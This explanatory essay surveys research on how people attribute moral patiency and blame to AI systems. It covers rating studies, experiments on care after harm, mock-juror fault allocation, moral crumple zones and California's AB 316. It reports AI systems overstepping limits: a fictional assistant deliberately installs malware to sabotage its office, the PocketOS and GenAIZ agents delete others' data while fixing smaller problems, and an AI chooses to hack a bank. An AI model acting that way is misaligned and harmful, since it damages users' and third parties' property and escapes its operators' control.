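Ratings of real systems provide a rough check, because Replika resembles the companion and AgentGPT resembles the business agent. The 26-entity study described Replika as a companion with a virtual human-like body that provides emotional support. Replika received higher moral patiency ratings than five other systems, including Alexa and Siri. The study did not detect a difference between Replika and AgentGPT, although the companion's advantage looks large in the sums.

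The most likely reason is that a forced choice magnifies small differences. Someone who would rate one AI at 24 out of 100 for moral patiency and another at 26 may choose the second every time. Typecasting effects were also easier to detect when Gray and Wegner had people compare Michael with Jeffrey directly.

Another reason may be that most participants had only read two sentences about Replika, whereas people who talk with it for months can become much more attached. The conjoint study cites research by Laestadius and colleagues, who found that some users felt guilty about causing their Replika's "death" when they deleted the app. Some users of AI companions have also campaigned for AI welfare.

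### Have the ratings changed since?

Ladak and colleagues presented the 26-entity ratings in April 2025, and AI agents have improved a lot since then. Contact with more capable systems may change people's minds. The study describes an earlier experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, in which people attributed more agency and more experience to ChatGPT after seeing its responses to just three short prompts.

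Participants who were more familiar with AI also rated the 14 systems higher on moral patiency, though not reliably higher on moral agency. Patiency ratings rose by only 1.8 points out of 100 with each step on the familiarity scale. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 47 percent in 2025, before the ratings came out. The share was 48 percent in February 2026, so growing awareness is unlikely to have changed the ratings much since.

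In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people make sense of AI. They analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found that people still debate whether AI is a passive tool or a humanlike "digital mind", and struggle to assign responsibility for its effects on society. Their data end in 2024 and include no new ratings of particular systems. For such ratings they cite the 2025 study, which they summarize as placing AIs in a fairly narrow band between rocks and humans, with a good deal of variation inside it.

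*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* similarly ranks ChatGPT and Wysa above Alexa and below more autonomous systems in perceived agency. This ranking comes from a review of earlier research, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement.

Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed representative samples of Americans about AI in general, and found that people perceived more mind in AI and felt more moral concern for it in 2023 than in 2021. In the 2023 survey, 20 percent believed that some existing AI was sentient, and 10 percent believed that ChatGPT was. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* reports that by late 2024, 17 percent believed that some existing AI was sentient and another 38 percent were unsure. The drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that belief in sentient AI was spreading quickly.

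In late 2024, only 11 percent of a comparison sample from Prolific believed in sentient AI. The 26-entity study and the conjoint experiment both recruited from Prolific, so their participants may have rated the 14 AIs somewhat lower than the wider public would.

*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) found that people who called current AI agents socially intelligent mostly based this on observable behavior, such as seeming pleasant and responding to emotions. They relied much less on the idea that agents have intentions or agency. This suggests that people can find an agent pleasant to interact with before they think of it as having agency, although judging an agent socially intelligent isn't the same as blaming it or caring about it.

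No published study appears to have repeated the 26-entity ratings with the agents of 2026. Sentience Institute, which ran the 2021 to 2024 surveys, ran another wave in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*). That wave can extend the trend for AI in general, but only new ratings of named systems would show whether a coding agent with access to a company's live data now ranks closer to AgentGPT or to the Tesla.

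## What happens to care after an AI does harm

In the Corion and conjoint experiments, the AIs that people cared more about hadn't done anything wrong. Agents that act more on their own will sometimes do damage, as the one at PocketOS did. Moral typecasting predicts a loss of care only once there is a moral act to judge, so cases where an AI has hurt someone are a fairer test of the trade-off prediction.

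### The assistant that sabotaged its own office

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested this in two preregistered experiments with American participants. In the first, 720 people read about either an "AI-based chatbot assistant" or a human personal assistant whose department has an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts everyone else's work, and many employees get a scolding. In the other version, the assistant follows standard procedure, downloads the necessary software and keeps working.

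Participants rated how likely the assistant was to do six good things, such as saving someone in danger, and six bad things, such as breaking the law against orders. The researchers call these ratings positive and negative moral agency, but the ratings measure what people expect the assistant to do, which isn't quite the same as blame. The measure of care was six statements about moral treatment, much like those in the Corion experiments.

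After the sabotage, people expected far more wrongdoing from the assistant. On a scale from 1 to 7, expected wrongdoing rose from 2.63 to 4.53 for the chatbot and from 2.67 to 5.30 for the human. People also cared less about the assistant. The paper's averages for care toward the individual assistant seem to contain a misprint, but the test statistics imply a drop of about 0.8 standard deviations across the chatbot and human assistants.

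The sabotage also changed how people saw assistants that had done nothing wrong. People who read about a chatbot's sabotage expected more wrongdoing from chatbot assistants in general (up 1.19 points), and people who read about a human's sabotage expected more from human personal assistants in general (up 0.82). Care for the whole group fell by 0.37 points for chatbots and 0.36 for humans. So in this experiment people generalized from one assistant to the rest about equally for machines and humans.

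### One bad AI and all the others

In the second experiment, the researchers told the same story to 684 other people but called the assistant Ezal. They chose this name because pilot participants had found it neither very human nor very machine-like. They described Ezal as either "a human assistant" or "a smart artificial assistant", and participants rated Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general. The table shows how many points each rating changed when Ezal committed the sabotage.

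| Rating | Ezal is an AI | Ezal is human |
|---|---|---|
| Ezal is likely to do wrong | +2.79 | +2.88 |
| Ezal is likely to do right | −1.55 | −2.27 |
| Ezal deserves moral treatment | −1.25 | −1.69 |
| Ezal's whole group is likely to do wrong | +1.10 | +0.10 |
| Ezal's whole group deserves moral treatment | −0.63 | −0.25 |

Care for the AI fell from 4.89 to 3.64, a large effect (d of about 0.8). That is only slightly below the middle of the scale, so people didn't stop caring altogether. Care for the human fell from 6.45 to 4.76, leaving the human saboteur with about as much care as the innocent AI. By the paper's own averages, the human lost more care than the AI, although its discussion section says the opposite.

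The double standard in the paper's title is only about how much a single case changed people's expectations of the whole group. One AI's sabotage made people expect more wrongdoing from all AIs, while one human's sabotage hardly changed what they expected from humans in general. Even after the AI's sabotage, people expected less wrongdoing from AIs (3.61) than from humans (4.15).

The evidence for the double standard is weaker for care. Manoli and colleagues report that the fall of 0.25 points for humans was not statistically significant, but judging by the averages and standard errors they print, it is unlikely to be due to chance. Ratings for humans were bunched near the top of the scale, so a small fall in points is fairly large compared with the spread of the answers. Care fell by about 0.45 standard deviations for AIs in general and 0.4 for humans in general. It would be odd if one person's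 sabotage at an office made people care less about humans in general, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it in either direction.

The researchers suggest that one AI's behavior counts against all AIs because people see them as much alike, as they tend to do with any group they don't belong to. They cite 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, in which an algorithm's failure in a government welfare program affected opinions of other algorithms more than a person's failure affected opinions of other people. However, in Ezal's story, unlike in the first experiment, the assistant had a name, the groups were much broader, and participants rated both groups instead of one. Any of these differences might explain why people stopped generalizing from one human to others.

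The story is also a little strange because the chatbot wrecks the office to get out of work. Real agents seldom have such a human motive. The PocketOS agent, for example, was apparently trying to fix a problem. The researchers excluded about 18 percent of recruits in each experiment, mainly for failing a check on whether the assistant was human or an AI. Some of those people may have assumed that an assistant who behaved this way must be human.

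### Which capacities a harmful robot loses

People may care less about a harmful AI because they see less mind in it. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* reports three experiments on this question, all about an elderly man who falls or is about to fall.

In the first study, 125 people read about a robot caregiver that either attacks the man or fails to support him when he trips. In the second, 112 people saw a picture of a robot that attacks him with a club, stretches out its arms to him or doesn't react. In the third, 129 people watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicks him in the back or runs over and kneels beside him. The table shows how much the attack changed three kinds of perceived mental capacity, in standard deviations. A dash means no reliable difference.

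| Comparison | Agency | Consciousness | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, against failing to help (text) | −0.5 | −0.4 | – |
| Attacks, against reaching out (picture) | – | – | −0.4 |
| Kicks, against running to help (animation) | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

People always attributed less of some capacity to the attacker, although which capacity varied. The researchers conclude that people dehumanize harmful robots much as they dehumanize harmful people, and in the animation the pattern was similar for robots and people. Khamitov and colleagues proposed dehumanization as a rival to typecasting for human wrongdoers.

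The picture experiment complicates that conclusion, because it is the only one with a robot that does nothing. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the capacity for experience at 2.42 for the unresponsive robot, 2.67 for the attacker and 3.39 for the robot that reached out. So reaching out raised the rating relative to doing nothing, and attacking did not lower it. The animation had no neutral robot, so it is unclear whether the kick lowered the ratings or the kindness raised them.

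This also counts against typecasting. People thought the robot that reached out was more able to feel than the one that stood still, whereas typecasting predicts the opposite. The evidence isn't strong, since the overall test for the three capacities fell just short of significance and the researchers note that the kind robot's face may have looked frightened. But it concerns the case where typecasting makes its most distinctive prediction.

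In the text experiment, participants rated the attack as much more wrong than the failure to help, but barely more intentional (2.86 against 2.40 out of 7). Both ratings are near the "definitely accidental" end, so many participants may have pictured a malfunction. A broken robot would seem to have less self-control, so the lower agency rating might have little to do with dehumanization. This explanation doesn't work for the animation, where people saw the kick as clearly intentional and still attributed less agency to whoever kicked.

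None of the three experiments measured care, and the link between seeing a mind in a machine and caring about it is fairly weak. Participants did rate how much the old man suffered, and their ratings were somewhat lower when the other character was a robot (5.68) than when it was a human (6.09). People may therefore take the harm itself less seriously when a machine does it.

### Cruel animals and unlikeable do-gooders

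Research on animals suggests that harmfulness can affect care without changing how much of a mind people think an animal has. Across four studies, Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) found that people gave harmful animals less moral standing, and that neither the animals' capacity to feel nor their intelligence explained this. In *Cruel nature*, they argue that psychologists had overlooked harmfulness by concentrating on these two traits.

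Their third study is the most useful for AI. It separated an animal's disposition to harm from its ability to do so, and found that the disposition, not the ability, lowered the animal's standing. If people think about machines in the same way, they would care less about an AI that means harm, even if it had no power to do any, and would still care about a very powerful AI with good intentions. The ratings of real systems fit this, because the Tesla can kill people and yet was among the four AIs that participants cared about most.

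The fourth study found that the effect mostly reflected concern for human welfare. People apparently mind less when a harmful animal hurts other animals. Judgments of moral standing therefore depend partly on whether the creature is on the side of humans. The conjoint researchers gave the same explanation for why cooperative AIs received more care.

The human experiments by Khamitov and colleagues help separate the effect of harm from that of dislike. Ninety people read about David, who was either likeable and harmful, likeable and harmless, or unlikeable and helpful. The unlikeable, helpful David scored 6.06 out of 7 for moral standing, about the same as the likeable, harmless David (6.03), although people liked him much less. The likeable, harmful David scored 4.46, about a point and a half lower than the other two.

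The separation isn't perfect, because people liked the harmful David least of all, despite the researchers' efforts to make him likeable. In an earlier study, about a taxi driver who tortures stray animals, the effect on moral standing disappeared once the researchers adjusted for liking. But the ratings of harm and liking in that study correlated at −0.90, so adjusting for liking also removed most of the variation in the harm ratings.

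In the same research, white-collar criminals lost nearly as much moral standing as violent ones (4.13 and 3.94, compared with 6.33 for a teacher), although people rated the violent ones as more harmful. So a wrongdoer can lose moral standing without being physically dangerous, which matters for AI agents because most of them are only software. The victim's identity also made a large difference. Participants rated a mugger's moral standing at 3.57 when they imagined that he had mugged their own mother, and at 4.79 when his victim was a gang member.

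### Typecasting, dislike of the dangerous, and ownership

There are at least three explanations for why people care less about an AI after it does harm.

The first explanation is typecasting. Gray and Wegner would expect care to fall because the AI now looks like a doer. The fall in care for Ezal fits this, but most of the other evidence doesn't. The theory also predicts that people who help others will receive less care, but in the first study by Khamitov and colleagues, a man who spent his nights feeding and sheltering people was rated 6.12 for moral standing, while one who worked in retail was rated 5.89. Typecasting also doesn't obviously explain why people cared less about AIs that weren't involved in the sabotage. The theory has better support for perceived sensitivity to pain, which Manoli and colleagues didn't measure separately.

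The idea that people dislike what is dangerous explains more, since they would then withdraw care from anything that seems ill-disposed toward them or the people they care about. This would account for the animals, the mugged mother and the spread from one AI to all the others, because someone who thinks AIs are much alike will see one saboteur as a warning about the rest. It also fits an earlier finding, cited by Manoli and colleagues, that people withheld sympathy from immoral people in need even when their misdeeds had nothing to do with their suffering. People may be reacting to ill will more than to danger, though, since the animals' disposition mattered more than their ability to act on it.

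The ownership explanation is that harm makes people think of a machine as somebody's property. When a dog bites a stranger, people want to know whose dog it is. Bowman-Smith, Goulding and Friedman (2018), in *Children hold owners responsible when property causes harm*, found that this way of thinking develops early, and argue that people treat property as an extension of its owner. If a harmful AI looks like a possession that someone failed to control, people would hold the owner responsible, and the owner might lock it up or scrap it without seeming to wrong it. People would then care less about the AI for much the same reason that, according to the tool prediction, they don't blame it.

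However, the finding about children is that ownership affects judgments of responsibility, whereas this explanation needs harm to make people think of ownership. Another problem is that the human Ezal lost more care than the AI did, even though nobody owns a human assistant. Ownership might add to the loss for machines, but something else must reduce care in both cases, and it is probably enough to explain most of the loss for the AI.

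An experiment could distinguish the three explanations by varying what the AI does and whether anyone owns it. The table shows how much care each explanation predicts, relative to care for an AI that has done nothing remarkable.

| What the AI does | Typecasting | Dislike of the dangerous | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues someone | Falls | Holds or rises | Little change |
| Harms an ordinary person | Falls | Falls | Falls |
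| Harms a violent criminal | Falls about as much | Falls less | Falls about as much |
| Harms an ordinary person, but nobody owns it | Falls | Falls | Little change |

The cleanest tests are the rescue for typecasting and the ownerless AI for ownership. Participants might find an ownerless AI hard to imagine, so the story could describe one that keeps running after its developer has gone bankrupt. It would be easier to ask people directly how dangerous the AI seems and how much it seems to belong to someone, then check which answer correlates with the loss of care. This would be weaker evidence, because people who have just read about an AI wrecking an office are likely to rate it worse on everything.

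### Autonomy or wrongdoing?

The trade-off between responsibility and care seems to come from wrongdoing. People cared more about the AI when its autonomy rose and nobody did anything wrong, but they cared much less about an AI that did wrong.

The two effects can be roughly compared, because both sets of experiments asked how people should treat AIs in general. Describing Corion as autonomous raised care by 0.44 standard deviations in the first autonomy experiment and by an average of 0.24 in the largest. A single story of an AI's sabotage lowered care by about 0.45. That drop would cancel the whole gain in the first autonomy experiment, and it is nearly twice the average gain in the largest.

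Most people won't have such a story in mind at any given moment. If the two effects simply add up, and a share p of the public is thinking of an AI that did serious harm, the average change in care is:

change = gain from autonomy − 0.45 × p

With the lower figure of 0.24, care falls overall only if p is more than about 53 percent. With the higher figure, p would have to be nearly 100 percent. This calculation is crude, because participants answered minutes after reading about Ezal and Manoli and colleagues didn't test whether the effect lasted. A real incident might fade from memory within weeks, or it might stay in the news for months and do more damage than a short story about an office.

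Autonomy still matters indirectly. It gives a system more opportunities to do harm, and it makes people more likely to see the harm as the system's own doing, as with the AI that chose to hack the bank. Care should fall less for an AI that sabotages an office on its user's orders than for one that thinks of the idea itself. None of these experiments varied autonomy and harm together, so this is a guess. If it is right, autonomy should increase care for an AI that behaves well and reduce it further for one that does harm, so a study that averaged over both could easily find no effect.

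People cared less about AIs in general after Ezal downloaded the malicious software, even though many of these systems only do what they are told and their autonomy hadn't changed. This is the best reason to think that autonomy isn't the direct cause of the drop in care.

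## Mock jurors told that the AI cannot be at fault

In the bank-hacking experiments, people could blame the AI as much as they liked. A jury in an American court has to divide the fault among people and companies, because an AI system is not a legal person and so can't be a defendant or pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who receives the share of blame that would otherwise go to the AI.

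The researchers recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors in cases about accidental harm. Each participant judged two of four cases. In every case, a victim had lost $100,000 and was suing both the person who used an AI system called GenAIZ and the company that deployed it.

- Fake kidnapping: A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, including GenAIZ, and shares recordings in which she begs for rescue from kidnappers. A scammer uses one of them to trick her husband into paying a ransom.
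- Weight-loss plan: A man with a kidney condition follows a GenAIZ diet that his friend passed on, adds the friend's own suggestion of fasting, and ends up in the hospital.
- Leaked manuscript: An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to GenAIZ, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers. The author loses a book deal.
- Data loss: A restaurant owner tells GenAIZ to fix his slow website. It deletes old files to free up space, and most of them belong to the neighbor who shares his server.

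The data loss case resembles the one at PocketOS, where an agent also deleted business data while trying to fix a smaller problem.

Participants first learned that an action counts as "legally relevant fault" only if it showed a lack of care, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. They then divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. Of the 190 participants who passed an attention check in both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one.

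The mock jurors assigned fault to the AI mostly when it had helped to cause the harm. They assigned it some fault in about 40 percent of answers for the leaked manuscript and 37 percent for the data loss, compared with 16 percent for the kidnapping and 10 percent for the diet. In the kidnapping case, the police couldn't tell which tool had made the recording, and in the diet case, a doctor testified that the plan itself was safe.

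Mock jurors were no more likely to blame an AI that decides to delete files than one that repeats its training data, contrary to what the bank-hacking results might suggest. But the two cases differ in many other ways. Nguyen and colleagues never varied the AI's autonomy within a case, so their experiment can't show whether autonomy changes the AI's share of the fault or who gets that share when jurors are told the AI cannot be at fault.

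Participants did consider the AI's independence. One gave GenAIZ 65 percent of the fault for the data loss because it had deleted the files without checking with anyone, and saw no separate fault in the company. Another gave it 35 percent but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

### Where the AI's share goes

The researchers then told participants that the AI was not a legal person and had them divide the fault again among the other three. They call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the fault goes to the victim or the user instead of the company.

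Three participants happened to divide the fault for the leaked manuscript in exactly the same way at first, but their second answers differed.

| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Participant 167, without the AI | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Participant 99, without the AI | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Participant 33, without the AI | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

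The looser measure of leakage takes participant 167's answer as the standard, because the company absorbed all of the AI's fault:

leakage = rise in the victim's share + rise in the user's share

This gives 0 points for participant 167, 8 for participant 99 (2 + 6) and 25 for participant 33 (15 + 10). Participant 33's figure is larger than the AI's original 15 because this participant also took 10 points off the company.

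The stricter measure allows for people who drop the AI from the list and keep everyone else in proportion. Each remaining share then grows by the same factor:

expected share = first share × 100 / (100 − AI's share)

With 15 points on the AI, the factor is about 1.18, and the expected shares are 11.8 for the victim, 47.1 for the company and 41.2 for the user. Participant 99's answer matches these shares after rounding, so it no longer counts as leakage. Participant 33 gave the victim 13.2 points more than expected and the user 3.8 more, so the leakage is 17 points.

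The researchers ignored very small gains, which could come from rounding. Among the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, they found leakage in 71 (73 percent) on the looser measure. For the stricter measure, they left out two answers that had given the AI all the fault and found leakage in 26 of the remaining 95 (27 percent). The victim's share rose in 40 answers on the looser measure and 13 on the stricter one.

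The choice between the measures depends partly on who ought to answer for an AI. The looser measure fits the view that a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee. One participant wrote in the diet case, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Participant 99 thought the people and the company should share the responsibility. The looser measure counts this as leakage, although participant 99 didn't think any worse of the victim or the user relative to the company. So the 73 percent mainly shows that most people who blame an AI don't pass all of its fault to the company. The 27 percent is better evidence that some people find new fault with the victim or the user.

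Even the stricter figure may be too high. Some people change their answers when asked twice, and the experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault again with the AI still on the list. The researchers reminded participants of their first answers, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the changes. But participant 33 seems to have changed their mind about the company as well as reassigning the AI's share of the fault.

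The sample is also small. The 97 answers came from 74 people, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 9 points. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and each decided alone after reading a one-paragraph story. Real jurors hear lawyers argue over who was careless and then have to persuade one another. Deliberation might expose or spread weak reasons for blaming the victim.

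### What the shift costs the victim

Under a rule called comparative negligence, a court deducts the victim's share of the fault from the damages. On a $100,000 loss, the author would get $90,000 under participant 167's division of fault, $88,000 under participant 99's and $75,000 under participant 33's.

Other rules set a threshold, such as a 50 percent bar, which leaves a victim with nothing if they have half the fault or more. Suppose a juror first gives the victim 45 points of fault and the AI 15, and splits the other 40 between the company and the user. If the juror then moves the AI's points to the company, the victim's share stays at 45 and the victim gets $55,000. If the juror instead divides the AI's points among the other three in proportion to their shares, the victim's share rises to about 53 and the victim gets nothing.

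| Victim's share, before and after | Share deducted | 50 percent bar | Any fault bars recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 10 (participant 167) | $90,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| 10, then 12 (participant 99) | $88,000 | $88,000 | $0 |
| 10, then 25 (participant 33) | $75,000 | $75,000 | $0 |
| 45, then 45 (invented, company absorbs all) | $55,000 | $55,000 | $0 |
| 45, then 53 (invented, in proportion) | $47,000 | $0 | $0 |

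The last row would not count as leakage on the stricter measure, but the victim still loses $55,000, even though the juror thinks no worse of him. With 15 points on the AI, this happens to any victim who starts between 42.5 and 50 points. The looser measure therefore matters for compensation, even if it is weaker evidence of what jurors think.

The reverse is true under contributory negligence, the rule in the last column, which bars recovery for a victim with even 1 percent of the fault. Keeping the parties' shares of fault in proportion makes no difference, because a victim with no fault still has none and a victim with any fault already gets nothing. The victim loses out only if a juror who had assigned him no fault now assigns him some.

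These figures assume that both defendants can pay. If the user has no money and each defendant owes only their own share, the author collects $55,000, $47,000 or $30,000 from the company, depending on the participant. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims collect everything they are owed from any careless company or user. This would help when participants shift blame to a user who has no money, but not when they shift it to the victim.

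Jurors rarely seem to undo the shift once they see how it affects damages. In the last stage of the experiment, participants learned rules for calculating damages and divided the fault a third time, while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive. Of the 258 answers from people who had learned a threshold rule, 10 crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from people who hadn't. One participant cut the victim's share from 50 to 49 while giving essentially the same explanation as before.

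A real jury faced a similar task in 2025, when it had to divide fault for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The driver, George McGee, was looking for his dropped phone when his car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing a bystander, Naibel Benavides Leon. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. The judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

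The victim in this case had done nothing wrong. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver instead, and in most states a driver with 67 percent of the fault would have collected no damages. Nobody asked the jurors how much they blamed Autopilot itself, so we can't know whether some of the 67 percent they assigned to McGee was originally blame for the software.

### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for it, which protects the technology. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

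One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who spent most of their flying time monitoring it. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. By the standards for certifying autopilots, the software had worked correctly as long as it gave the pilots enough time to take over, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed.

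Elish sees the same pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Headlines blamed human error, but the operators had no gauge that directly showed how much cooling water was in the tank.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The local police chief quickly suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognize the woman as a pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026). The driver had been looking down before the crash, so some of the blame was fair. Elish objects that operators get more blame than their control over the system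 justifies.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests two reasons for this: the operator's failure to step in is usually the most obvious human cause, and the operator is often the easiest person to sue. Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation.

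In the mock-juror experiment, the nearest human was the user. Jurors increased the user's fault in 48 of 97 answers on the looser measure and 16 of 95 on the stricter one, slightly more often than they increased the victim's. This fits Elish's account only loosely, because the operators she describes had little control, whereas the editor in the manuscript case chose to upload a novel that a friend had entrusted to him.

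The bank-loan experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people shift responsibility to an AI's human teammate because the AI seems to have little autonomy, so the human seems like the one with real choices. The shift was about as large for a filing error as for falsified financial records, and how much mind people saw in the AI didn't explain it. If lack of autonomy is the reason, a more autonomous AI should take some of the blame off the people who work with it. The crash of Flight 447 is a reason for caution, though, because the pilots were blamed even though the plane was highly automated.

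### Blame with little sign of a mind

After finishing, the mock jurors rated how far the AI systems they use in daily life can plan and control themselves (agency) and feel pain and pleasure (experience). These ratings hardly predicted how much of the fault they had assigned to GenAIZ. The correlation was 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, and neither was reliably different from zero. Joo had found correlations of 0.36 and 0.39.

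The most important difference is probably which AI people had in mind. Joo asked about the AI in the story, while Nguyen and colleagues told participants to forget GenAIZ and think of systems such as ChatGPT. Someone can believe that ChatGPT has no self-control and still picture GenAIZ as reckless. Blaming an AI may also lead people to see more mind in that AI, which would raise the correlations in Joo's study but not those among the mock jurors.

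The measurements were also less sensitive. Two-thirds of the mock jurors gave a zero for both pain and pleasure, and most gave GenAIZ no fault at all, so there was little variation to correlate. The two questions about agency agreed only moderately with each other, with a reliability of 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One can correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability:

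0.12 / √0.60 ≈ 0.15

This is still far below Joo's figure, so noise in the agency ratings can't explain the gap by itself. The legal training may have contributed, because tests of carelessness and foreseeability focus on what a party did rather than what it can feel.

The kind of machine may matter too. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, 48 people in Japan played a money game with a human, a robot and a computer, and the researchers set it up so that players earned less than they expected. The more a player thought the robot could feel, the more responsible they held it for the poor result. There was no such link for the computer, though with only 48 players that could be chance. GenAIZ is more like the computer. Joo's AIs were software too, but at least one had a human name, Mia, and the story called it "she". The most likely explanation is that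 perceived mind affects blame when people judge a particular, somewhat humanlike machine, and matters much less when they apply legal tests to a product.

### Wanting to punish a machine

Blame often comes with a wish to punish. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people want to punish an AI, even though it is a strange thing to punish. In the main study, 3,315 Americans read a story about a harmful act in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. The story described the agent as either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous".

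On a scale from 0 to 3, people's wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the human. People thought the machines were barely aware of what they were doing (0.54, compared with 1.92 for the human).

Before reading the story, participants assigned to a machine rated, from −2 to 2, what punishing one would achieve. They doubted that it would deter future offenses (−0.75) or satisfy the need for retribution (−0.89). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay damages. Many people therefore wanted to punish a machine after saying that it would do little good.

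Not every participant showed this conflict. Some wanted no punishment at all, and those who expected punishment to deter tended to want more of it (a correlation of 0.34). Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want to punish machines to reform them, since participants did think that machines could learn from their mistakes. But their data count against this, because belief in reform did not correlate with the wish to punish. They also suggest that people want to teach other humans that the act was wrong, which seems more plausible because it doesn't require the machine to feel or understand anything.

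Unlike the mock-juror experiment, this one varied autonomy. People held the autonomous agents more responsible and wanted to punish them more, both by about 0.23 standard deviations. The effect was similar for humans and machines, and a little smaller than the one Dawtry and Callan found for a more sophisticated military robot. This is further evidence that autonomy modestly raises blame.

People also held a supervisor less responsible when the AI or robot was completely autonomous, but held the others involved, such as the manufacturer, more responsible. The finding about supervisors fits Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation. But a "completely autonomous" machine leaves its supervisor with little to do, whereas the pilots of Flight 447 still had a duty to take over. Greater autonomy may therefore reduce blame for the person overseeing the machine only if it also removes their duty to step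 in.

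## Liability laws that leave the AI out

The mock jurors had to leave the AI out of their verdicts because real courts do. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia explained why in a 2024 decision. Jake Moffatt had asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares while arranging travel after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

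According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

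The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, quotes the line about a separate legal entity as the airline's own argument. But the words were Rivers's, filling in reasoning the airline hadn't given, so the case is weak evidence that companies try to blame their machines.

Rivers's reasoning also suits a chatbot better than an agent, since an agent can do things a web page can't, such as delete a database. Schneier's own argument covers agents too. He thinks the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, just as a company is bound by contracts that its employees sign. He also cites a German court, which ruled in June 2026 that Google is liable for its AI search summaries because they are an expression of Google's business.

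The comparison with employees works even for an AI that makes its own choices, because employees make choices too. A court could agree with everything people thought about the AI that chose to hack the bank and still hold a company liable. But employers are usually liable only for what employees do as part of the job. If courts applied that limit to AI, a company could argue that its agent had acted outside its assigned work, and the argument would get stronger as agents became more autonomous.

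### California's missing defense

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend themselves by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule, introduced as AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. An analysis for the California Legislature gave the example of an AI that misdiagnoses a patient, where the defendant might argue that they aren't liable because the system acted independently. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*, labor unions supported the bill, while the industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

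AB 316 removes a defense but doesn't create new liability. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim still has to show that the defendant was careless, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. PolicyRisk's *California AB 316* adds that each side can point to the fault of other people or companies. An AI is neither a person nor a company, so this doesn't let either side assign fault to it.

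The exception for foreseeability could be large. The law bars defendants from arguing that "the agent did it by itself", but they can still make the similar argument that "nobody could have predicted that the agent would do this". The more freely an agent chooses its methods, the easier it is to make this argument honestly. It should work best for the first accident of a given kind, because after that everyone has had a warning.

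Jurors in a negligence case decide whether the defendant was careless and how to divide the fault. If the public comes to blame agents more, AB 316 offers limited protection in both decisions. Like one of the mock jurors, a real juror might blame the AI and see no separate fault in the company. That could clear the company even if its lawyers never mention autonomy, because the law restricts only what defendants can argue. California also uses comparative negligence, so jurors who find the company at fault can still move some of the AI's share to the victim.

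### Defective products and biased decisions

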